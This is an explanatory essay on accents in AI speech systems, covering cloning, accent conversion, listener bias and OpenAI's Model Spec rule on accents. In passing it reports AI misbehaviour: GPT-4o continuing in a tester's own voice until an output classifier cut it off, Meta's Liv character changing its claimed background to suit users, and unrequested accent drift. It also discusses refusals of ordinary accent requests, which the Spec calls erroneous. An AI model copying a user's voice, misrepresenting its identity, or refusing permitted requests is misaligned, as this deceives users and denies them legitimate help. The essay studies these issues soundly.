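A longer sample doesn't fully solve this, because systems have trouble separating a speaker's voice from their accent. The ideal training data would contain the same people speaking in several accents, but few people can do that consistently. *AccentBox* trained an accent identifier on volunteers' recordings. It was right 96 percent of the time for speakers in its training data and 43 percent for new ones, so it had largely memorised which speaker had which accent. After several changes, including training that discouraged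 it from recognising individuals, its accuracy on new speakers rose to 56 percent, compared with 8 percent for guessing among the 13 accents. A cloning system that used the improved identifier produced more convincing American and Irish accents than the alternatives, according to listeners from those countries.

The encoding can also lose the accent. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* tests this by comparing recordings of the same word, such as "first", by two Scottish speakers and one from southern England. An encoding that preserves accent should place the two Scottish recordings closer together. Encodings trained for speech recognition lost much of the accent information, probably because a recogniser has to write "first" whether or not the speaker pronounces the r. Encodings taken from the early-to-middle layers of a model without that training kept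 more. Accent loss therefore depends partly on the choice of encoding, and collecting more Scottish speech won't restore what the encoding discards.

Cloning has the opposite problem when the voice has to speak another language. A French speaker's clone often speaks English with a French accent, because the system treats the accent as part of the voice. *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reference recording, which has native pronunciation but sounds like the same person. For 20 French speakers, this removed 73 percent of the French that language-identification software still detected, but made the voice match slightly less closely. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) generates one artificial voice in both languages and subtracts the difference between the two versions, which is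 mostly accent.

Both methods are designed to produce native-sounding speech, which suits a language lesson. But a French actor whose film is dubbed into English might prefer to keep her accent.

### Accents in two commercial services

Drift like this also affects people who choose a voice from a menu. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested Speechify and ElevenLabs, two popular services that sell ready-made voices and clones. They generated 58 samples in voices that the companies labelled African, American, Australian, British or Indian. Each of 250 people rated five voices labelled with their own accent, without knowing about the match, and guessed each voice's accent from the same five options. The table shows how often their guesses agreed with the company's label.

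| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed, they mostly heard an American or British accent. An Indian customer who picked an "Indian" voice from ElevenLabs in 2024 would therefore probably have got a different accent. The label "African" is also very broad. ElevenLabs offered only Nigerian voices under it, and a Kenyan might reasonably not hear her own accent in them.

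The same listeners scored each voice for naturalness and intelligibility on a five-point scale. ElevenLabs scored 0.29 points higher than Speechify, and there were no reliable differences between accents. This is weak evidence that the services treat accents equally. If listeners thought a voice labelled "Indian" sounded American, its good score is little evidence of the quality of Indian voices. The comparison was also imprecise and could have missed a difference between accents as large as the one between the two companies.

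Michel and colleagues also cloned the voices of real speakers from a public archive. Another 250 people compared each clone with the original and scored how accurately it reproduced the accent. ElevenLabs averaged 78.5 percent and Speechify 69 percent, so ElevenLabs was better at copying an accent from a recording, even though its labels were less accurate. Listeners did not consistently find either real or cloned speech more natural.

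The researchers also interviewed 26 people and played them clones of their own voices. Eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and others said it had given them the wrong one. ElevenLabs' clones were generally closer, but six people felt that these exaggerated the accent or sounded as if they had gone "through a filter". An Indian participant said the only Indian voice in her voice assistant was unlike her own speech and sometimes felt as if "somebody's mocking you". She used the default voice instead.

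Participants didn't always want an accurate clone. Some found ElevenLabs' realism alarming because of the risk of fraud. A few said they might use their clearer, less accented Speechify clone to give a presentation. Participants recruited through the researchers' contacts may be more internationally minded than most people, but their answers show why accent match alone is a poor measure of whether a voice serves its user.

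### Who judges the accent

Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026), in *CodecMOS-Accent*, collected ratings on a much larger scale. They ran recordings of 32 speakers with ten English accents through 24 systems. Nine compressed and rebuilt the recording, and 15 cloned the voice to say something new. Each of 25 listeners rated 784 samples from 1 to 5 for naturalness, for whether the speaker was the same as in a reference clip, and for whether the accent was the same.

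Nineteen of the listeners were American, three English, two Canadian and one Scottish. The table compares average ratings from listeners who shared the speaker's accent with those from listeners who didn't.

| What listeners rated | Same accent | Different accent |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings: accent match | 4.83 | 4.65 |
| Real recordings: naturalness | 4.15 | 4.03 |
| All samples: accent match | 4.24 | 3.96 |
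| All samples: speaker match | 4.12 | 4.00 |
| All samples: naturalness | 3.62 | 3.49 |

For real recordings, both clips came from the same person, so the correct score for accent match was always 5. Listeners gave scores closer to 5 when they shared the speaker's accent. The difference in naturalness could have been due to chance for real speech alone, but it was statistically significant when the synthetic samples were included. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because most of the models were trained on American English, so their output sounds more natural to Americans.

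Average scores may therefore give American voices a small advantage when most raters are American. A developer who used these scores to choose between accents could mistake the raters' familiarity for better synthesis. The size of the advantage is uncertain. Most of the "same accent" ratings come from Americans judging Americans, so the gap could also arise because the systems clone American voices better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many non-American listeners to rate the same American samples. The statistical test also compared thousands of ratings from only 25 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

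A bigger concern is that listeners from elsewhere may miss mistakes that are obvious to locals. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) asked listeners from Scotland and Australia to compare voice clones of two Scottish and two Australian speakers with the real speakers saying the same sentences. The listeners marked the parts of words where the accent differed. Most noticed a difference in "futile", for example, which British and American speakers usually pronounce differently.

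The Scottish clones scored between 2.0 and 2.5 out of 5 for accent, and the Australian ones between 2.8 and 3.2. One of the two cloning systems, MaskGCT, had averaged 4.5 for accent in the mostly American test. The results of the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the speakers differed and hearing the same sentence twice makes errors easier to catch. The Scottish listeners gave 3.6 and 3.9 to a third system, which kept the original pronunciation because it rebuilt the real recording, so harsh scoring alone doesn't explain the clones' low scores.

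Zhong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people heard real and synthetic versions of their own voices and told them apart 87 percent of the time, mainly by accent and rhythm. A company that advertises clones as indistinguishable from the original may have tested them only on people who don't know the speaker.

### What current assistants offer

On 16 November 2026 Google announced 66 regional voices for the Gemini app on Android and iOS. They cover US, UK and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. Ten are for the UK (Hall, 2026, *Wey aye, man*), including Geordie (from Newcastle), Scouse, Brummie (from Birmingham), Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents*). The UK voices also include Multicultural London English, one of the accents that listeners marked down in the English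 hiring experiment.

Google calls these "dialects", but by the usual linguistic definition they are mostly accents. Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and tried not to exaggerate regional differences. Keverenge contrasts this with the doorbell company Ring, which put local slang in some of its Scottish greetings.

The voices have no regional labels, and Gemini won't name the accent it is using if asked. A user who wants a Newcastle accent has to play the samples until she hears one. Leaving out labels avoids the kind of mislabelling that Michel and colleagues found, but it makes it harder to check which accents are included. Keverenge reports that Gemini has previously changed accent mid-conversation, and Google hasn't confirmed that the update fixes this. The expansion adds no African, Caribbean or Australian variety of English.

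*Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports on an unreleased Google feature that may soon let people create a voice by describing its accent, tone and speed in writing. Lin and colleagues tested only open systems, so their results don't show how Gemini will perform, but they suggest that it should be tested on each accent separately.

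OpenAI has let developers control voices with written instructions for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* describes a model that followed instructions such as "speak like a pirate" but used only preset voices at launch. By December 2025, some business customers could supply custom voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports "improved accuracy across dialects" for these voices, but gives no figures by dialect and no list of accents. A style instruction also differs from a supported accent, because a developer can ask for a Welsh accent but nobody has promised that a Welsh listener will recognise the result as Welsh.

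### How users respond to an assistant's accent

People tend to favour machines that sound like them. In *Similarity Is More Important Than Expertise* (2007), Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues had 96 Americans and Swedes listen to tourist information in English, spoken with an American or Swedish accent. Listeners rated the voice with their own accent as more knowledgeable, even when it described a city in the other country.

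Prestige can work against this preference. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that Americans sometimes find a British-accented assistant more credible than one with their own accent. It also reports that people have rated assistants with Black American voices as less competent but friendlier. Ratings of human speakers show a similar split between status and warmth. Accent effects can weaken when a voice is obviously artificial.

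Ravi and colleagues ran an experiment with 33 schoolteachers, who worked in groups of three with a voice assistant called Phoenix. One task was to rank the items most worth saving from a sinking ship. Phoenix had a British, Indian or African American voice, and the language model that wrote its replies received no information about which voice was used. Afterwards the teachers rated Phoenix's proficiency, manners and personality, and drew what they imagined it looked like.

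The ratings didn't differ reliably between accents, but the drawings did. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British voice drew a machine, and one compared it to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Twelve of the 17 who heard the Indian or African American voice drew a person. On video, one group with the British voice used Phoenix as a reference tool, while a group with the Indian voice gradually began asking for its opinion. A group with the African American voice turned to Phoenix for approval and lost patience when it repeatedly got their ranking wrong.

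The British result is the opposite of what we would expect from prestige alone, since the high-status accent made Phoenix less of a colleague. Ravi and colleagues suggest that this is because people are used to hearing British accents from fictional computers and commercial assistants. Other differences could also explain the results, since a different researcher supervised each accent, each accent had only one voice, and the Indian voice was based on a male one while the others were based on female ones. The sound also failed for two of the four groups meant to hear the African American voice, leaving six people. Teachers in a group influence each other, so the 33 people are effectively a small sample of 11 groups.

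These studies suggest that users bring existing judgements about accents to their assistants. It is much less clear whether a default accent strengthens or changes those judgements, because one-off experiments can't measure this. A reliable Nigerian-accented assistant might gradually make the accent sound more authoritative. But French gained status in Montreal after its speakers' economic position improved, and a voice on a telephone doesn't improve the economic position of Nigerians. A default accent can also pressure users to change how they speak. Some people in Liang and Wassink's survey imitated the assistant to make themselves understood, and most of them were presumably copying a mainstream American voice.

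### Converting a live speaker's accent

Accent conversion changes a real person's accent but keeps the words and, as far as possible, the voice. Its main commercial use is in call centres. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, was using software from the American company Sanas to alter the accents of Indian staff during calls. Krisp, known for removing background noise from calls, sells a similar product.

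Neither company publishes its full design, but live conversion generally works like this:

1. The agent speaks into a headset, and software on the agent's computer receives the sound before the calling program does.
2. The software removes background noise and cuts the speech into short slices, as a recogniser does.
3. An encoder turns the slices into a description of the sounds that keeps the words but as little of the accent as possible.
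4. A second model predicts how somebody with the target accent would pronounce those sounds.
5. A synthesiser generates the new speech in a voice modelled on the agent's, and the caller hears it a fraction of a second later.

An encoding trained for speech recognition suits the third step because it discards accent, the same property that spoils a Scottish clone.

Accent conversion software has to work quickly during a live call. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets telephone standards, advises keeping the total delay in each direction below 400 milliseconds, and people start to notice delays well below that. The software therefore can't wait for the end of a sentence. It can change a single vowel quickly, but rhythm and stress are harder to change in time because they depend on whole words and phrases.

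Training a conversion system is also difficult because hardly anyone can record the same sentence in both an Indian and an American accent. Developers can create artificial pairs instead, for example by converting an American's recording to the agent's voice. *AccentBox* notes that conversion systems work only for the pairs of accents they were trained on, so a product built for Indian accents may be of little use to Filipino speakers.

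*Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) describes a way to reduce the accent of a synthetic voice without extra training. Yang and Hansen compare a synthesiser's internal activity for accented and native speech, then use the difference to steer it away from the accent as it generates new speech. Listening tests and voice-matching software indicated that the output still sounded largely like the original speaker. The method starts from text, so it would suit a cloned voice better than a live call. Yang and Hansen call the result "accent-free", a habit that Markl and Lai criticised, since native speech has an accent too.

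#### Understanding, abuse and conformity

The first argument for accent conversion is that customers understand agents more easily, so agents repeat themselves less and calls are shorter. Teleperformance told Bloomberg that the software raised customer satisfaction and shortened calls. Krisp told TechCrunch in 2025 that early tests in call centres had increased the share of calls ending in a sale by 26.1 percent and revenue per booking by 14.8 percent. The companies reported these results themselves, and the results cover outcomes that employers want. Sales could have risen because customers understood the agents better, because customers showed less prejudice, or because better agents tried the software first.

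Conversion may also protect workers from callers who insult them for sounding foreign. Sanas's founders have said the idea for their software came from a friend whose accent made his call-centre job harder. Long before such software existed, Indian call centres trained staff to change how they spoke. The sociologist A. Aneesh, who worked in one for his 2015 book *Neutral Accent*, describes how they tried to remove regional features from workers' English. An agent who uses conversion software instead can speak normally at work and may find the job less tiring.

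The objection to accent conversion is that it still removes the accent. It hides the accent from hostile customers without making them less hostile, much as Baugh's Standard American English got him appointments without making the landlords fairer. If most agents use the software, those who refuse may look like poor performers. Customers may also get less practice listening to Indian accents, which could make unconverted speech harder for them to understand. In 2022 SFGATE accused Sanas of wanting "to make the world sound whiter". The company says the problem is how people react to accents, not the accents themselves.

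Accent conversion can also introduce errors that the customer doesn't notice. If the encoder confuses "sixty" with "sixteen", she hears the wrong number in a clear American voice and has no reason to question it. She would be more likely to check if she heard an unfamiliar accent. The risk is greatest for agents whose sounds the encoder represents least consistently, and they are also the people the product is meant to help.

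Accent conversion can relieve workers or discipline them, depending largely on who controls it. An agent who can turn it on for an abusive caller and off for a friendly one benefits from it. If the employer requires it on every call, it becomes a condition of the job, like the accent training it replaces. The software could also run at the customer's end, as a listening aid for people who have trouble with a particular accent. The agent would then speak as usual, and the customer would know that a machine had changed the voice.

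## When an assistant imitates an accent

An assistant can also change accent during an ordinary conversation, without conversion software. A user might ask for the change, as when a parent wants a bedtime story told by a Scottish dragon. The assistant might also drift into an accent nobody requested, or pick up the user's accent and, in rare cases, the user's voice.

Whether a requested accent is welcome depends largely on how the assistant performs it. An unrequested accent is a fault even if it's accurate, because the user didn't choose it and may wonder what prompted it. Copying one person's voice raises questions of consent and fraud that imitating an accent doesn't, since thousands or millions of people share an accent.

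### OpenAI's written rule

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The edition that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February contains a rule headed "Use accents respectfully". Under this rule, the assistant should be willing to speak in all types of accents, without exaggerating them or adding stereotypes. It should keep the same accent throughout a conversation unless the user explicitly asks for a change, in which case the content, style and vocabulary should stay the same.

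In one of the rule's examples, a user asks for a greeting in an Italian accent. A realistic accent is fine, but "Hello-a, how are-a you today?" breaks the rule because it exaggerates the accent and changes the words. Most Italian words end in a vowel, and some Italians do add a short vowel to English words that end in a consonant. But "hello" already ends in a vowel, so the extra "a" comes from comedy rather than from how Italians speak.

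Another user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent. The assistant should give the same explanation it would give in any other accent. It shouldn't ask the user to imagine a tortilla factory in the cloud, and it shouldn't refuse. OpenAI labels the refusal "erroneous".

In the Nepalese example, a user asks about Mount Everest. The assistant should answer in the voice it was already using, because a question about the Himalayas isn't a request to sound Nepalese. The user then asks it to continue in a Nepalese accent. The good reply gives the mountain's height and changes only the pronunciation and rhythm. The bad reply opens with "Yes, my friend!" and praises brave sherpas instead of giving the height. Its tone is friendly and its pronunciation might be perfect, but it changes the content when the user asked only for a different accent.

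In the remaining example, an assistant is speaking as an old lady when the user asks it to rephrase a question more intelligently. It should choose more formal words and keep the voice. Switching to a man's voice breaks the rule. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't switch to Received Pronunciation when asked to sound clever, because that would repeat the judgement of listeners who rate speakers with prestigious accents as more competent.

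These examples suggest that someone who reads only the transcript shouldn't be able to guess which accent the user requested. This check doesn't work for dialects, because someone who wants a story in Scots expects Scots words. Some requests are ambiguous. "Talk like a Geordie" could mean the Newcastle accent alone or the vocabulary as well. The assistant could ask which the user means, or start with the pronunciation and let the user request more.

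OpenAI gave the rule "user" authority, which means that users and developers can override it, but only explicitly. A user's Nigerian accent therefore doesn't count as a request for a Nigerian accent in reply. A game developer could explicitly ask for an exaggerated accent, unless the result would break a stronger rule, such as the one against hateful content. Users and developers can also override weaker guidelines implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing.

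### Whether the rule is still in force

OpenAI (2025) kept the same wording in the edition it published on 27 October. The update described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's honesty about its own limits.

The Model Spec edition of 29 October 2026 changed much more. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that five values now organise the document, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

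OpenAI may well have removed the accent rule too, because it belonged to a section on audio and video that OpenAI had described as "style guidelines", but it kept some of those guidelines. Newsroom America doesn't mention accents, and nor do Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) or KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's list of changes. These accounts don't confirm whether the rule survives, so quoting the 2025 wording as current policy would be unsafe.

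Classifying an accent rule as style is odd. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar objection to the removal of instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't consider stylistic preferences. His objection seems at least as strong for accents. Using bullet points is a matter of taste, but a reference to a tortilla factory characterizes Mexicans, including those who never hear the answer.

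If the rule has been removed, more general principles could still cover some of the same cases. KIberblick reports that the new edition tells the model not to use context "merely because it is available", so a model that can hear a user's accent would need another reason to reply in it. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so a parent who asks for an Italian accent on Monday should get the usual voice on Tuesday. Another default is to follow relevant social norms, which discourage mockery, though people disagree about what counts as mockery.

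None of these principles clearly makes it a mistake to refuse to imitate a Mexican accent. And the instruction to match people's preferred style could encourage a model to guess that a Glaswegian wants a reply in a Glaswegian accent. The models also may not do what the text now requires. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't fully follow the Spec, and Constantin reports that it has acknowledged the same about the new edition.

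### Guidance from other developers

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies in many parts of the world now publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec. However, OpenAI's 2025 text appears to be the only one with worked examples about accents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Anthropic's approach leaves accents largely to the model's judgement. Google's aim of not exaggerating Gemini's regional voices applies to how it made one set of voices, not to what Gemini should do when users ask for another accent.

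Users can check an assistant's behaviour against worked examples. Anyone who hears the assistant talk about brave sherpas can point to the sentence that forbids it. Judgement may cope better with cases the examples don't cover, such as a request that falls between accent and dialect, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

### When the assistant copies the user's voice

The best-documented case of unintended copying comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. The model's 2024 system card describes a conversation in which it suddenly exclaimed "No!" and continued in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI called such events rare.

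The card doesn't explain the cause, but it may be the way GPT-4o generates speech. The model predicts the next sound from the conversation so far, which includes the user's voice, so continuing in that voice is a plausible prediction. Text models sometimes make a similar mistake by writing the user's next message after finishing their own reply.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices made with voice actors. It added a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is talking and ends the conversation if it doesn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 percent of its alarms were false in English and 5 percent in other languages.

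The share of false alarms in real use could be much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier wrongly flags one normal conversation in 1,000, and the model copies a voice in one conversation in 100,000. Then about 99 percent of the alarms would be false, even if the classifier never missed a copied voice. Any test for something rare has this problem. OpenAI also warned that the system might unnecessarily cut off conversations in languages other than English, so the protection could serve people who speak those languages worse.

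The classifier checks who seems to be speaking, so it may miss a change of accent. A preset voice that began to drop its r's as the user does could still sound like the same actor.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also limits the assistant to the preset voice that the user or developer has selected, and neither of them can override this rule. The assistant may change its tone, pace and vocabulary as much as a human could when adjusting their own voice. A requested accent is within that range, since an actor can put on an Irish accent and remain recognisable, but reproducing the user's voice is not.

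The stricter rule makes sense because a voice identifies a person, and a fraudster with a convincing copy can telephone that person's parents or bank. American courts have sometimes protected voices too. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Nobody owns an accent, and no individual can give permission on behalf of everyone who has it. Imitating an accent mainly risks ridiculing the people who speak with it, rather than impersonating any one of them.

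### Accents that change without a request

Later reports mostly concern smaller faults. Gemini has changed accent mid-conversation, and OpenAI warned in its notes on a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode that tone and pitch could vary unexpectedly. It is unclear from these reports how often such changes happen or whether they happen more to users with particular accents.

A speech language model predicts each sound from the conversation so far, which could lead it to change accent just as it led GPT-4o to copy a voice. People in recorded conversations often talk to others from the same place, so a reply in the user's accent may be a likely continuation. The topic could also change the accent, for example if many recordings about Everest feature Nepalese speakers. If a user asks for a few words of Hindi, the English that follows might keep traces of Hindi pronunciation. Nobody has shown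 how much each of these possible causes contributes.

Users can't see why an assistant's accent changes, so they may reasonably take the change as a comment on themselves. Several participants in the voice-conversion study took randomly assigned replies this way. A random shift to an Indian accent would probably bother an Indian user more than an American one, who has less reason to suspect mockery.

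Text-based systems can also imitate a group. In 2023 Meta introduced a text-based character called Liv, presented as a Black mother. By the time the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah wrote about Liv in January 2025, the character had described its family background differently to different users. Meta removed it that month. Changing a claimed identity to suit the user is worse than changing pronunciation, but in both cases the system presents itself as a member of a group based on a guess about the user.

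### Why people imitate each other

People also pick up each other's accents, often without noticing. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Howard Giles began to develop an explanation now called communication accommodation theory. According to the theory, people "converge", or speak more like the person they are talking to, when they want approval or easier communication, and "diverge" when they want to emphasise a difference.

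Richard Bourhis and Giles demonstrated divergence in 1977 with adults learning Welsh. A speaker with a prestigious English accent asked them why they were studying a dying language. Learners who valued their Welsh identity answered in stronger Welsh accents, and some added Welsh words. People learning the language for their careers didn't react this way.

Convergence seems to vary with people's feelings about the speaker's group, so it isn't a simple reflex either. In 2010 Molly Babel had New Zealanders repeat words after an Australian speaker. Their vowels moved towards his, and moved further among people whose scores on a test of unconscious attitudes favoured Australia. Whether he had supposedly flattered or insulted New Zealand made no reliable difference, which suggests that the imitation depended more on feelings about the group than on a deliberate response to him.

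Listeners can react badly when a speaker converges too much towards them. Giles and Smith (1979) played English listeners recordings of a Canadian who adapted his pronunciation, speed and message content to them in different combinations. Listeners liked some adaptation, but reacted less well when he adapted all three. Patronising speech to old people can cause a similar reaction, because the speaker adapts to a stereotype of old age instead of to the listener's hearing or understanding.

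Imitation may also help people understand. In *Imitation Improves Language Comprehension* (2010), Adank, Hagoort and Bekkering tested how well Dutch speakers understood sentences in an invented accent. For practice, some participants then only listened, while others repeated the sentences in their own accent, wrote them down, or imitated the accent. One of the imitating groups couldn't hear their own voices. In a second test, the people who had imitated the accent had improved the most.

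The person doing the imitating benefited, so the experiment supports having a language learner imitate an assistant rather than the reverse.

### When people hear imitation as mockery

The anthropologist Jane Hill studied what she called Mock Spanish, the joking use of Spanish by white Americans who mostly don't speak it, such as "no problemo" and "el cheapo". The speakers usually mean to seem relaxed and funny. Hill argued that their jokes also rely on and convey a stereotype of Spanish speakers as lazy, cheap or dishonest. A listener who didn't know the stereotype wouldn't see why "el cheapo" was funnier than "cheap". She also pointed out the double standard that white speakers could mangle Spanish for fun while Latinos faced criticism for small signs of Spanish in their English.

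Ben Rampton found a less one-sided form of imitation among teenagers in an English town. In *Crossing* (1995), he describes how teenagers with white, Caribbean and South Asian backgrounds used each other's ways of speaking, including Panjabi, Creole and an exaggerated Indian English. He called this "crossing". It could be a sign of friendship, but the teenagers didn't treat it as acceptable from everyone. White teenagers tended to avoid Creole around Black peers who might object. The teenagers used the exaggerated Indian English to tease teachers, among other things, and it kept its associations with incompetence and deference even when a South Asian teenager made the joke.

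Shilpa Davé's *Indian Accents* (2013) examines professional performances. She uses "brown voice" for the generic Indian accent of American film and television, which marks a character as foreign however long the character has lived in the United States. Her best-known example is Apu, the shopkeeper in *The Simpsons*, voiced by the white actor Hank Azaria. South Asian actors also have to perform brown voice when casting directors expect it. The problem therefore lies both in who performs the accent and in using one version to represent hundreds of millions of people.

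### Which of these reasons apply to a machine

An assistant has less reason than a person to shift its accent toward the other speaker's. It doesn't need the user's approval, and it doesn't learn to understand an accent by speaking it. Communicating more clearly is still a good reason to adapt, but an assistant can usually do that by speaking more slowly or using a familiar word, without changing its accent.

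A developer may have a commercial reason to make an assistant imitate its user's accent, since the tourist-information experiment suggests that people tend to trust voices that sound like their own. An assistant that adopts a user's accent without telling her could gain her trust even if its answers are no better. If she picks the accent from a menu, she at least knows why the assistant sounds like her.

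Hill's argument applies to machines with little change. She didn't claim that people who say "no problemo" intend to insult anyone, so a model's lack of such intent doesn't make "Hello-a" harmless. The listener still has to know the stereotype to get the joke. Davé's criticism may apply even more strongly to a model than to an actor, because if a popular assistant has one version of an Indian accent, everyone who asks it for that accent hears the same version.

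Rampton's findings are harder to apply to assistants. The teenagers he studied knew each other, and anyone who disliked an imitation could complain or retaliate. An assistant doesn't know who else is listening when a phone is on loudspeaker, and the people it imitates usually can't respond. It therefore can't rely on the familiarity that sometimes made crossing acceptable.

A spoken assistant has to use some accent, even though it grew up nowhere and belongs to no community of speakers. If that lack of background were a reason never to imitate an accent, it would also rule out the assistant's default American one, since the assistant is no more from Ohio than from Oaxaca. The more useful questions are whether the user chose the accent, whether people who have that accent recognise it, and whether the words stay the same.

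When an assistant's voice always has an Indian accent, people hear the accent as how the assistant talks. When an American-sounding voice switches to an Indian accent on request, the switch draws attention to the accent as a performance, so listeners are more likely to hear mockery. If a user asks for more than a sentence or two in the accent, offering a separate voice based on native speakers would reduce that risk.

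### Hard cases

#### Actors and language learners

An actor preparing for a part has good reason to ask for an accent, and accuracy matters more to her than politeness. If the assistant softens a Belfast accent to avoid exaggerating it, or gives her a stereotype, she'll rehearse the wrong accent and may perform it on stage.

Some exaggeration is useful in teaching. A dialect coach teaching a Belfast accent might hold a vowel for two seconds so that the student can hear where it starts and ends. The student has asked for a demonstration of one sound, and nobody mistakes it for how people in Belfast speak. The 2025 rule against exaggerated portrayals is a default that an explicit request overrides, so an assistant could do the same for a student who asks and otherwise keep to the rule.

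A learner who is moving to Glasgow may want to practise listening to Glaswegian, and Adank's result suggests she should imitate it too. She may not be able to tell whether the assistant's version is any good. Synthetic voices often reproduce some accents badly, so the assistant should tell her when its version is unreliable. The August 2026 edition of the Model Spec added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which applies here.

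Learners also ask about their own accents. OpenAI's 2024 system card describes training GPT-4o to answer such questions cautiously, for example by saying that someone sounds British, and to refuse to judge how intelligent a speaker sounds. This distinction is sensible because a learner can use information about her vowels, but an estimate of her intelligence from her voice would be worthless.

#### Comedy

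Comedy depends on exaggeration, but a rule against exaggerated accents still allows jokes about something other than the accent. A character in a sketch may have a Nigerian accent and be funny because he is a terrible dentist, and a realistic accent does no harm to that sketch. The accent itself becomes the joke if the dentist is competent and the audience is supposed to laugh at his vowels.

In 2004, Elaine Chun analysed the Korean American comedian Margaret Cho's use of "Mock Asian", a stereotyped imitation of Asian accents. Chun argued that audiences could hear it as criticism of racist stereotypes, partly because Cho is Asian American and partly because of how she framed the jokes. An assistant that produces the same sounds has neither that identity nor that framing. The user might be a comedian working on material about her own mother, but the assistant can't confirm that, and the recording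 may be shared without the explanation.

OpenAI's handling of racist jokes offers a partial model. In February 2025, OpenAI recommended refusing requests for them in one sentence. By October, it preferred a short explanation followed by an offer of jokes that don't insult people for their race or ethnicity. For an accent sketch, an assistant could help write the scene and perform the characters realistically, leaving any exaggeration to the comedian. Some comedians would find this too timid, since the Spec lets users override the accent rule, but a user can't consent on behalf of the people being joked about.

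#### Accents with a history of ridicule

The 2025 rule treats all accents alike, but a bad imitation doesn't harm every group equally. White actors voiced the Black characters in *Amos 'n' Andy*, an American radio comedy that began in 1928, and so continued the conventions of blackface shows through voice alone. Many listeners also know that speakers of African American English face discrimination in housing and employment. A silly Swedish accent is much less associated with this kind of mockery and discrimination.

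Even an accurate Indian accent may sound like mockery, because Apu's accent exaggerated sounds that many Indian speakers of English use, and people have learned to laugh at some of them. The comedian Hari Kondabolu, who made the 2017 documentary *The Problem with Apu*, has described Azaria's performance as a white man imitating a white man who is mocking Kondabolu's father. A synthetic Indian accent based on American television could add another layer of imitation.

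Azaria announced in 2020 that he would no longer voice Apu. An assistant's developer can't quite do the same, because removing every Indian accent would also affect Indian users who want an assistant that sounds familiar. It is better to put more work into the accents with the worst history. Developers can record and pay people who have those accents, ask other speakers to judge the result, and avoid using the accents for comic effect in advertising or demonstrations.

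#### A user who shares the accent

If a man from Glasgow asks for a train time and the assistant replies in a Glaswegian accent he didn't request, he might be pleased, or he might think it is making fun of him. The more obvious the change, the more likely he is to feel mocked. People from Glasgow sometimes react the same way to an English colleague who starts saying "aye".

People don't always want a machine to speak the way their own group does. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah and colleagues had 498 speakers of African American English and 487 users of queer slang answer questions with written suggestions from an AI system. Some received suggestions in Standard American English and others in their own variety. Both groups relied more on the standard version. Speakers of African American English also trusted it more, though users of queer slang felt that the version in their slang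 had more social presence.

The study used written suggestions, so its results don't show how people would react to a spoken accent with ordinary grammar. A poor imitation of the dialect may also have put people off. But the study is good evidence against assuming that users want an assistant to talk as they do. Some participants may have learned to associate standard English with competence, as French speakers in Montreal once did with English, in which case their preference would be real but also a product of prejudice.

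An assistant should let the user decide whether it imitates their accent. If the user explicitly asks, for example by saying "talk like me," it can match their accent while keeping its preset voice. It can also list a Glaswegian voice in everyone's settings, so that nobody is offered it because of how they sound. This works even when the assistant can't identify the user's accent.

#### Refusing altogether

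A company worried about offence could stop its assistant from imitating any accent. This rule would be easy to enforce, and it would prevent imitations that bring in stereotypes such as tortilla factories. But the assistant would still speak in its default accent, usually a mainstream American one, as if that were not an accent.

A partial ban on accents is worse than a full one. If an assistant will imitate a British butler but declines to sound Mexican, a Mexican user learns that it treats her ordinary way of speaking like a slur, as something too offensive to say aloud. Actors and language learners also lose useful help. The harm from one refusal is small and easy to miss, because people don't post recordings of polite refusals.

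An assistant can still be right to refuse when it can't do the accent well, as long as it says so, for example with "I can't do a convincing Nepalese accent". If it says only "I can't do that", the user has to guess whether the problem is with the software or the accent.

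## How to test whether an assistant handles accents fairly and respectfully

Users rarely notice that an assistant treats them differently from other people, because they hear only their own conversations. To find such differences, testers have to make the same requests in many voices and compare the results.

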